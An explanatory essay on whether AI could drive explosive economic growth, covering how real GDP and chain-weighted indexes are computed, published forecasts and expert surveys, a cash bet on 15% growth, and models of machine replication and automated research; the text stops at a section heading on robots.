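# Whether AI will make the economy grow fast, and how cheaper goods change what people buy

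## Growth rates, real GDP and spending shares

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the goods and services that an economy produces. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) estimates that the United States economy has grown steadily at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and some economists expect that machines able to do most human work would push growth to 10%, 30% or more a year. Others expect much less, partly because when a good becomes cheap, people seldom spend all the money they save on more of it. They buy better versions of it, services, or new kinds of products, and growth then depends on how fast producers can supply those.

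An economy produces haircuts, steel and software, which have no natural unit in common. The way statisticians add them together affects how fast total output appears to grow.

### Nominal GDP, real GDP and the deflator

Nominal GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of all final goods and services produced in a year, at that year's prices. Final goods and services exclude anything firms use up in making something else, so the flour in a loaf of bread is counted only as part of the loaf. Nominal GDP can rise because the economy made more or because prices went up. Real GDP removes price changes, so it tracks quantities and quality.

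Statisticians convert nominal spending on a good into real output by dividing it by a price index, the deflator, which is set to 100 in a reference year. In an example from *Estimating Methods* (2023), the handbook of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles GDP, $14 of spending with the price index at 112 comes to $12.50 of real output. The index also has to allow for better products, since a laptop that costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast is in effect cheaper.

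Nominal and real GDP can grow at very different rates. In August, BEA (2026) estimated that nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in the second quarter of 2026, while real GDP grew at only 1.5%. It raised the real GDP figure to 2.2% the next month. On either estimate, higher prices accounted for most of the growth in nominal GDP.

### The share-weighted growth formula

For a single good, real growth is simply growth in quantity. For many goods, one has to value last year's quantities and this year's quantities at the same set of prices and compare the totals. If the prices are last year's, the comparison reduces to a rule:

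*growth of real GDP = the sum, over all goods, of (spending share × quantity growth)*

The spending share of a good is the fraction of all spending that goes to it. Suppose people spend $10 on good A and $90 on good B. Over the next year, the quantity of A grows by 50% and the quantity of B by 1%. At the old prices, A is now worth $15 and B $90.90, for a total of $105.90, so real growth is 5.9%. Good A accounts for 5 of those 5.9 percentage points, even though its initial spending share was only 10%.

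If A's share is instead 2%, with the same quantity growth in both goods, the $2 of A becomes $3, the $98 of B becomes $98.98, and real growth is 1.98%. Real growth is two-thirds lower than before, even though output of A is growing just as fast. As A's share approaches zero, real growth approaches B's growth rate of 1%.

Such a drop in share doesn't require unusual assumptions. If A's price falls by 40% a year while its quantity rises by 50%, spending on A falls by 10% a year (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9). With B's price constant, A's share goes from 10% to 2% in about fifteen years. Meanwhile, goods that improve slowly become relatively more expensive and take up more of the budget, which economists call the Baumol effect.

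### Why shares move

Whether a good gains or loses share when it becomes cheaper depends on how much more of it people buy. The price elasticity of a good is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when its price falls by 1%. Spending is price times quantity, so if the price falls by 10% and the elasticity is 0.5, buyers take 5% more and spending falls to 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945 of its old level. If the elasticity is 2, they take 20% more and spending rises to 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08 times its old level. At an elasticity of one, spending stays about the same (exactly the same for very small price changes), so a price fall raises total spending on a good only if its elasticity exceeds one.

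Computers seem to have been above that line in the years when they spread fastest. Steindel's *Chain-weighting* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, December 1995) reports that the price index for firms' office and computing machinery fell by an average of 11.0% a year between 1985 and 1995, while real spending on it grew by 20.9% a year. The dollars firms spent therefore grew by about 7.6% a year (0.89 × 1.209 ≈ 1.076). If falling prices explained all the growth in real spending, the price elasticity would be about 1.6. That is probably too high, because firms also grew during the decade and software makers found new uses for the machines, and both would have raised purchases even at constant prices.

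Demand depends on income as well as price. The income elasticity of a good is the percentage change in demand for it when income rises by 1%. If food has an income elasticity of 0.5, a household whose income rises by 10% buys 5% more food, and food's share of its budget falls from, say, 20% to about 19%. Goods with an income elasticity above one gain share as people get richer. When goods get cheaper, a household that buys the same things as before has money left over, much as if its income had risen, and income elasticities help determine how it spends that money.

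### Which year's prices: chain-weighting and the Fisher index

The formula above used last year's prices. This year's would have been just as defensible, and the answer would have been different. BEA's handbook shows how different with two kinds of fruit:

| | Year 1 quantity | Year 1 price | Year 2 quantity | Year 2 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | $0.20 | 20 | $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 | $0.10 | 20 | $0.20 |

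How much did the output of fruit grow?

- Old weights (year 1 prices): $6.00 ÷ $5.00 = 1.200, or growth of 20.0%.
- New weights (year 2 prices): $9.00 ÷ $8.50 = 1.059, or growth of 5.9%.
- Fisher index (the geometric mean of the two): √(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, or growth of 12.7%.

The calculation with old weights is equivalent to the share formula. Apples had 40% of spending in year 1 and their quantity doubled, which adds 40 percentage points to growth. Oranges had 60% and their quantity fell by a third, which subtracts 20, leaving growth of 20%. This is the highest figure because buyers moved towards apples, which became relatively cheap when oranges doubled in price and apples rose by only a quarter. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, describe this as the usual pattern: the goods whose output grows fastest tend to be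 those whose prices fall, or rise less than average. Old prices therefore give these goods more weight than new prices do.

The gap between the two answers is normally small over a single year but can be enormous over decades. Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of one fixed base year. Steindel illustrated the problem with an imaginary economy that makes only potato chips and computers. Between 1977 and 1992, chip output rises from 10,000 bags to 13,000, and the price of a bag rises from $2.00 to $3.50. Computer output doubles every five years, from one machine to eight, and the price halves each time, from $10,000 to $1,250. Total growth over the fifteen years is 253% at 1977 prices, 142% at 1982 prices, 82% at 1987 prices and 53% at 1992 prices.

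Real computers were behaving much like the imaginary ones, and every time BEA moved its base year forward it had to revise its figures for past US growth. According to Steindel, the move from 1982 to 1987 prices lowered annual growth for 1982–88 by an average of 0.3 percentage points. A fixed base year could also show growth where there was none. If a factory switched from making widgets to making computers in 1995, when the two sold for the same price, real GDP in 1987 prices would rise only because computers had been more expensive than widgets in 1987.

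BEA's remedy was chain-weighting, which computes real growth between each pair of neighbouring years with the Fisher formula, using only those two years' prices, and then multiplies the results together. Changing the reference year therefore doesn't change past growth rates. In the chips-and-computers economy, a simplified version that links five-year steps gives total growth of 108%.

Chained growth is 32.5% in the first five years, 27.2% in the next five and 23.3% in the last five, although computer output doubles in each period and growth in chip output barely slows. The price elasticity of computers in this example is exactly one, so spending on them stays at $10,000 while spending on chips more than doubles. Growth slows as computers' share of spending falls from a third to 18%.

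Some observers objected at the time that the new method would hide a growth spurt driven by high technology. Steindel answered that simply updating the base year to 1992 would also have lowered the figures for recent growth, and that wanting to report higher numbers was no reason to keep 1987 prices. A related dispute continues over whether real GDP ends up ignoring the goods that technology transforms.

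Chained-dollar figures for the parts of GDP do not add up to the total, and they exaggerate the importance of goods whose prices are falling rapidly, such as computers. To measure an industry's importance, BEA advises users to calculate its share from nominal spending, because the index uses those shares as weights.

### From growth rates to levels

An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* for *T* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting size. The same formula gives the growth rate needed to reach a given size in a given time. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, because 2^(1/15) is about 1.047, and growing tenfold in 15 years takes 16.6% a year.

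| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 11 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 46 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 706 times |

Raising annual growth from 10% to 30% affects the size of an economy far more than raising it from 2% to 10%, even though the growth rate triples in the first case and quintuples in the second. If three economies start at the same size, after 25 years the one growing at 10% is nearly seven times as large as the one growing at 2%, and the one growing at 30% is 65 times as large as the one growing at 10%.

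A technology can raise the level of real GDP without permanently raising its growth rate. If it makes the economy 20% larger than it would otherwise have been, with the gain spread over ten years, it adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Keeping growth that much higher permanently would require another 20% gain every decade.

### The 2% record and the meaning of explosive growth

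Income per person in the United States was about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*, an earlier survey by Jones. That is a nearly 17-fold rise, about what growth of 2% a year would produce over 144 years. The blog Nintil, using the economist Angus Maddison's historical data, gives growth rates of 1.95% a year since 1870 and 1.76% since 1800, so a steady 2% fits the period since 1870 better than the longer one.

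In an article excerpted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones lists the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet among the inventions that transformed living standards without apparently changing the long-run growth rate. This could mean that AI will not change it either. But Jones also raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without these inventions, in which case AI might be the next one to sustain it. The growth record alone cannot show which interpretation is right, and it includes no case of machines that can do everything workers do.

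The 2% is growth per person. Total GDP grows faster than that when population rises, and its growth rate varies from quarter to quarter. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) page shows US real GDP growing at annual rates of 2.5%, 2.2% and 3.4% in the first three quarters of 2026, though the third figure is an early estimate. The usual figure for world GDP growth since 1900 is about 3% a year.

Explosive growth is defined relative to that world figure and means growth of about 30% a year or more. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as ten times the normal pace, with the world economy doubling every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. The electrification of Britain and the United States lasted from 1880 to 1950, and Davidson observed that at ten times the pace it would have taken seven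 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review from the research group Epoch AI, tightened the definition. World output in a year must exceed 130% of its maximum over all previous years, so a quick recovery from a disaster does not qualify. Output here means the figure that statistical agencies would report if they worked under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest economies, included new products and sampled prices often enough. An economy could therefore change radically and still not meet the definition if the changes did not show up in measured real GDP.

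The share formula shows how demanding the 30% threshold is. Suppose AI transforms some goods while the rest keep growing at 2% a year. For total growth to reach 30%, output of the transformed goods must grow by 33% in a year if they make up 90% of spending, by 58% if they make up half, and by 282%, nearly a quadrupling, if they make up a tenth. If buyers then respond to falling prices by spending less on those goods, the growth required the next year is higher still.

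## How fast forecasters expect AI to make the economy grow

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from an extra less-than-a-tenth of a percentage point a year to an economy that doubles every year. They differ partly because some are for GDP and others are for GDP per person or total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Their end dates range from 2030 to 2050, and many apply only if AI reaches a certain level of ability.

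### Double-digit growth

Three of the best-known high figures come from people who work or have worked at AI companies. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote all three in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and treat them as claims about GDP in advanced economies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised in August 2026 "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s".

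Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year. Douglas's words would also fit two doublings over the decade, which is 15% a year, or three doublings, which is 23% a year. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both say "could", and none of the quoted statements includes a probability.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has forecast US GDP of $44 trillion by 2030, under certain conditions. That matches the most extreme of three scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive page from September 2026, where US GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. For that to happen, AI has to be more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, do nearly all of it without supervision, and create essentially no new knowledge tasks for people. Anthropic says this would probably require AI systems that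 improve themselves and firms that adopt them quickly.

The page uses a model from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). They treat the economy as a collection of tasks and ask how many of those tasks AI can affect, how often people use AI for them, and how much more productive it makes the work.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
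| Share of tasks AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities. The 15.4% rate applies only to the final year. GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 40% between mid-2026 and January 2030, an average of about 10% a year.

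Much of that rise comes from machines and buildings. Total factor productivity is only 13.4% higher than it would be without AI, but the capital stock is 56% larger because AI makes investment more profitable. GDP is 32% above the no-AI path, but it would be 21% above if the supply of capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, and 43% above if the supply responded without limit. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Some economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

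### The Acemoglu and Aghion–Bunel estimates

The lowest well-known estimate uses similar ingredients. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel each estimated how much AI would raise TFP over ten years. They used the same formula, and MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the numbers they put into it:

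*TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour's share of value added*

The reasoning resembles the share formula for real GDP. If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 27% cheaper, the economy saves 0.27% of its costs. The last term is needed because the savings apply only to labour costs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
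|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

Acemoglu calculates 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, while Aghion and Bunel calculate 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is higher than Acemoglu's by no more than a factor of three, but multiplied together they give an estimate about ten times as large. The share of exposed tasks makes the biggest difference. Raising only that input from 20% to 60% would increase Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66% to 2.0%.

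Acemoglu's first two inputs together imply that AI will take over tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* attributes this low figure to a distinction between easy and hard tasks. AI learns easy tasks quickly because success is simple to check. Diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire is hard because the right result depends on a lot of context and may never become clear, so Acemoglu thinks AI can only imitate the average person at such tasks. Workers who lose easy tasks to AI then move into hard ones, where AI helps little.

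The extreme inputs of Korinek and colleagues, put through a nearly identical formula, give 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 14.4% in six years, more than twenty times Acemoglu's ten-year figure. Their full model gives the 13.4% above. The formula is less reliable for results this large because it weights each saving by the task's present share of costs, and large savings change those shares. It also omits new kinds of goods and faster research, so neither 2024 estimate describes an economy in which machines can do everything people do.

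### Official forecasts and the surveys

Official forecasters expect almost no acceleration in growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects nine forecasts of average US GDP growth for 2025–29 from private firms and from bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and the International Monetary Fund. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. The paper also includes two forecasts for the late 2040s, of 1.3% and 1.6%.

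A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026 is the most detailed evidence on what economists expect. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the annualized growth of US real GDP from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, and from the beginning of 2045 to the beginning of 2050. For each period they gave one forecast based on everything they believed about AI, and one for each of three scenarios, in which AI progress was "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do.

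| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average. Even if it happens, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s is a rate that the United States last exceeded over a ten-year period in 1992–2001. Their uncertainty is wide, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%. The reason they gave most often for not expecting faster growth was slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned an ageing population,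 trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. One economist who expected a sharp acceleration still thought sustainable growth would be limited to around 20%, partly because people can consume only so much.

The survey's two time windows may miss the years of fastest growth. The survey defines rapid progress by the abilities AI reaches by the end of 2030, so the first window ends before those abilities have had time to affect much. The second begins fifteen years later. One economist gave a modest forecast for 2050 on the grounds that AI's effect on the level of GDP would mostly have happened by then. Someone who expected 10% growth through the 2030s, followed by a return to 3%, could give the same two answers as someone who expected 3% throughout.

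Low participation is another weakness of the survey. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other prominent names. When the researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region, the results changed little. They also suspect that historical charts on the screen may have pulled forecasts towards past growth.

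A different survey method gives much higher growth estimates. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save, and ran the answers through their model. The median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030, more than double what the public forecast when Karger and colleagues asked about GDP directly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers one year and the second is a five-year average. Still, people's views about AI seem to imply faster growth, in this model, than they predict when asked directly.

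The Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists, asked whether adopting AI will lead to a "substantial" increase in the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. Acemoglu answered that the applications needed for this did not yet exist, and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. Karger and colleagues report that most of the panel was unsure about the size of the effect. Because the question doesn't define "substantial", readers can't convert the answers into a growth rate.

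### Moll and Imas's baseline

Moll and Imas, writing in September 2026, think that economic growth of 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years and that rates above 10% are extremely unlikely. They stress that this is not a formal forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. Their baseline is about twice the growth rate that the official forecasters expect.

They do not base this on doubts about the technology. Moll and Imas believe that the explosion in capabilities predicted by technologists is already happening, and they accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. Their objection is that double-digit growth requires five things to hold together:

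1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and demand does not move to personal services, scarce physical inputs or anything else that still needs human work.
3. Someone can buy the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology then improves explosively.

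A list like this can make fast growth look less likely than it may be. Five independent conditions with a 70% chance each would all hold only 17% of the time, but these conditions are not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would also automate much other work. It is also doubtful that the fifth is necessary. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15.4%, and nearly all of the acceleration comes from automation and investment. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Automated research may matter more for keeping growth that high over many years.

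The second condition is harder to get around, because when automated goods make up a smaller share of spending, their output has to grow faster to raise total output by the same amount.

### The bet on 15% growth

Moll has also bet money on the outcome. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a document on Moll's website, records the terms that five people agreed on 15–16 August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession does not count.

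The bet uses BEA's official quarterly series and counts only humans as population, even if statisticians later include AI systems. It settles as soon as a BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, but a result between 14.5% and 15.5% must wait for BEA's third estimate. Later revisions do not change the outcome.

The odds are 4 to 1 against fast growth. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. All sums rise with consumer prices. The fast-growth side breaks even at these odds if its chance of winning is 20%, so the bet suggests that its members think the probability is higher than that and their opponents think it is lower. People betting on fast growth may also have reason to demand better odds, because money may be worth less to them if they win and the world is much richer.

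The threshold is so high that the "no fast growth" side could win even if the economy changed enormously. If income per person grew by 10% every year from 2027 to 2033, it would nearly double, but MacAskill would still lose. Most of Amodei's 10–15% range is also below the threshold. Anthropic's extreme scenario would just meet it, because its 15.4% is a logarithmic rate, equal to 16.6% as an ordinary percentage, or about 16% per person.

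*Explosive Growth Bet*, a blog post, describes a bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether the world's real output in any single year will exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 2043. A similar jump in world energy consumption would also count, so Barnett could win even if GDP statistics didn't reflect the change.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

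Some of these forecasters disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks is a claim about AI's abilities, and the resulting share of exposed tasks accounts for nearly half of the gap between his forecast and Aghion and Bunel's (on a logarithmic scale, because the inputs multiply). RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* examines another difference in capability by comparing AI that acts autonomously with AI that remains a tool. In its simulations up to 2045, autonomous agents raise annual GDP growth by 3.8 percentage points more than tools do on average, and by 2.6 points at the median. The average is higher because some runs produce very fast growth.

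Moll and Imas disagree with Amodei mostly about economics: how fast firms adopt AI, what people buy with the savings, and whether investment keeps up. About a third of the gap between the two 2024 estimates comes from disagreement over what share of exposed tasks is profitable to automate, which is also largely an economic question. Aghion and Bunel also expect the boost to growth to be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas, which depends on both economics and what AI can do.

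To try to measure which kind of disagreement matters more, Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Nearly 84% came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the likelihood of each level accounted for 0.3%. The split for 2050 was similar.

This is good evidence about the economists in the sample, but weaker evidence about the wider debate. Their median growth forecast to 2030 was 2.0% with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Because these figures are so close, even strong disagreement about which scenario will happen cannot add much variation to the forecasts. People who expect growth of 30% may also have in mind AI well beyond the "rapid" scenario, and the survey had no category for that. Another expert panel, surveyed in February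 2026, gave rapid progress higher odds than the main sample did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

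## How automating labour could make growth accelerate

People can add machines by saving and investing part of their income, but they can't add workers this way. If AI lets machines do all the work that people do, investment can also increase the supply of labour. How fast the economy then grows depends on how quickly machines produce enough to pay for more machines, and on whether they also speed up the discovery of new ideas.

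### Why more capital is not enough today

Economists often describe output with a formula called the Cobb–Douglas production function. With the exponents that Erdil and Besiroglu use, it is:

*output = A × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7*

Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment, and A is total factor productivity. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, because a worker gets less out of a second laptop than out of the first.

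Capital also wears out. In 2019 the United States had about $70 trillion of capital and produced about $20 trillion of output. Suppose Americans save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. They invest $4 trillion and lose $3.5 trillion, so the capital stock grows. But output grows more slowly than capital, so depreciation eventually catches up with investment. Growth stops when output is 6% higher than at the start. If Americans saved 40% instead, growth would stop when output was 43% higher. With a fixed workforce, lasting growth has to come from A.

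### Machines that build more machines

If machines can do every job, a larger machine stock brings its own workers, and doubling it doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the growth of such a machine stock in a form equivalent to:

*growth = saving rate × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation rate*

The size of the machine stock does not appear in this formula, so growth does not slow as the economy gets larger.

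In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much digital workers could produce. They started from a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and calculated that hardware with the same capacity would cost about $15,000. In their model, the best mix is 70% of investment in digital workers and 30% in other capital. Each digital worker then has about $6,400 of buildings and equipment and produces about $32,000 a year. An American worker produces about $111,000, but with $390,000 of capital. A dollar invested in the digital workers and their equipment therefore yields about $1.51 of output a year, compared with 29 cents for a dollar of American capital in 2019.

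At a saving rate of 20%, growth is 0.20 × 1.51, or 30% a year, before depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu treat depreciation as negligible, which is hard to justify for computer chips. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for a later Epoch AI model, assumes that AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and other capital 6.5%. If AI hardware makes up 70% of capital, average depreciation is about 23% a year, which cuts growth from 30% to 7%. Saving 40% of output would raise it to 37%.

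The cost of a digital worker affects the result even more. Erdil and Besiroglu report that hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. After two halvings, the same formula gives growth of 56% even with 23% depreciation. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations as they assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, growth is only 6% before depreciation, so the machine stock shrinks. If savings take about three years to become working machines, growth falls by about 40%. The formula therefore gives good reason to expect much faster growth once digital workers are cheap, but little reason to expect 30% in particular.

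The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that growth in such models eventually fades if doubling the machines even slightly less than doubles output. This is true in the very long run, but it may not matter for decades unless returns diminish quickly. Suppose doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^0.9 instead of 2. After the machine stock has grown a thousandfold, growth before depreciation has fallen from 30% to about 15%, which is still very fast. With an exponent of 0.7, it would have fallen below 4%.

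### More researchers, more ideas

Machine replication by itself produces fast growth at a constant rate. For the rate to keep rising, machines have to become more productive, which takes new ideas. Ideas differ from other inputs because using them does not use them up: a million factories can share one design. A standard equation for their growth is:

*growth of A = constant × A^(−φ) × research effort^λ*

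The exponent φ (phi) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps, and it is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. For A to grow at a steady rate, A^φ has to rise in proportion to effort^λ, so A rises in proportion to effort^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ/φ from a study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research effort eventually makes the economy about 25% more productive.

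Growth keeps accelerating if:

*λ/φ + β > 1*

β (beta) measures how much output rises when investors expand everything they can. If machines can do all work, β is about one. Doubling the machines, including those that do research, then doubles output directly, and better ideas raise it another 25%, so output rises to 2.5 times its original level. The economy can then build more than twice as many new machines, and the next doubling comes sooner. With human workers, β is only about 0.3, and doubling capital and research effort raises output by just 54%, so the feedback dies out.

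According to Erdil and Besiroglu, β could fall as low as 0.68 before acceleration stopped. They also think the theory fits history. For thousands of years, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth gradually sped up. Growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed. Electricity and computers did not restart the process because neither could replace workers in general. However, data on early growth are poor, and other theories give institutions a larger role than population.

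In the equations, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the model must break down before then. The model cannot show how large the economy would be at that point.

Automating research while people still do the production work has a weaker effect. Trammell and Korinek show that growth would then accelerate only if λ/φ exceeded one by itself, and 0.32 is far too low. But the ratio may be much higher for the technologies behind AI. They estimate that it is above one for AI software and about 5 for semiconductors, whose efficiency has grown five times as fast as the industry's research workforce. Both estimates could be too high, because some of the progress in each field may have come from elsewhere.

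AI could improve itself fast enough to automate production soon afterwards, if the following figures are roughly right. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50% that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for greater chip production alone. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

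These results depend on what counts as research effort. Standard models assume that enough weak researchers can match an excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If quality matters that much, running more copies of a mediocre AI system would add little.

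### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds

In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers of explosive growth: the feedback from ideas, the rapid growth of the digital workforce, and a one-off rise in output that is large and quick enough to count as explosive growth while it lasts.

They then estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth. They give five a 10–33% chance each: regulation, inputs that investment cannot expand, slow automation, AI systems that do not reliably do what their users want, and official statistics that miss the growth. They give the other four a 1–10% chance each: research that is harder than expected, people's preference for human-made goods, the fact that earlier technologies did not accelerate growth, and fundamental physical limits.

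If AI that can do nearly all human work arrives this century, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth in that time "about as likely as not", which they define as 33–66%. Like Moll and Imas's five conditions, the nine objections are not independent, since AI that is very good at solving problems would help people get around several bottlenecks at once. If the objections were independent, and each had a probability at the midpoint of its range, the chance that none of them held would be only about 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu do not calculate how strongly the objections are correlated, although the overall odds depend heavily on this.

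### The GATE model

Epoch AI's GATE model simulates a world economy with machine replication. Investment pays for chips and AI research, which determine how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers there are. Digital workers raise output, part of which is reinvested. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, but that growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50–70% of them.

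The speed of automation explains much of this result. With GATE's default settings, even unlimited AI labour in 30% of tasks would raise output by at most about 80%, not counting extra capital. That would sustain 20% annual growth for only about three years, so AI has to take over the tasks quickly.

In GATE, an imaginary planner who knows how automation will unfold invests whatever amount makes people best off in the long run. The planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. AI companies spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024, according to an estimate in the technical paper. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

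Other assumptions in GATE also raise growth. In the model, workers move immediately from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and no fixed supply of land or natural resources limits output. Physical tasks differ from mental ones only in how much computing they need, so slow progress in robotics cannot cause a separate delay. Tasks complement each other only moderately, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Epoch AI based that figure on estimates for capital and labour in the whole economy, which may not apply to individual tasks.

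GATE assumes that total factor productivity stays constant, which lowers its growth estimates because AI never speeds up research outside its own hardware and software. The model's fast growth comes from machine replication alone.

Potlogea and Ho added three assumptions meant to slow growth in the model: that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that workers cannot change tasks. With these assumptions, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive only near full automation. But even with the first two, the planner invests about 15% of world output in AI at the start. The 12% figure is therefore not an estimate of growth with investment near its 2025 level.

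### Robots and the physical world

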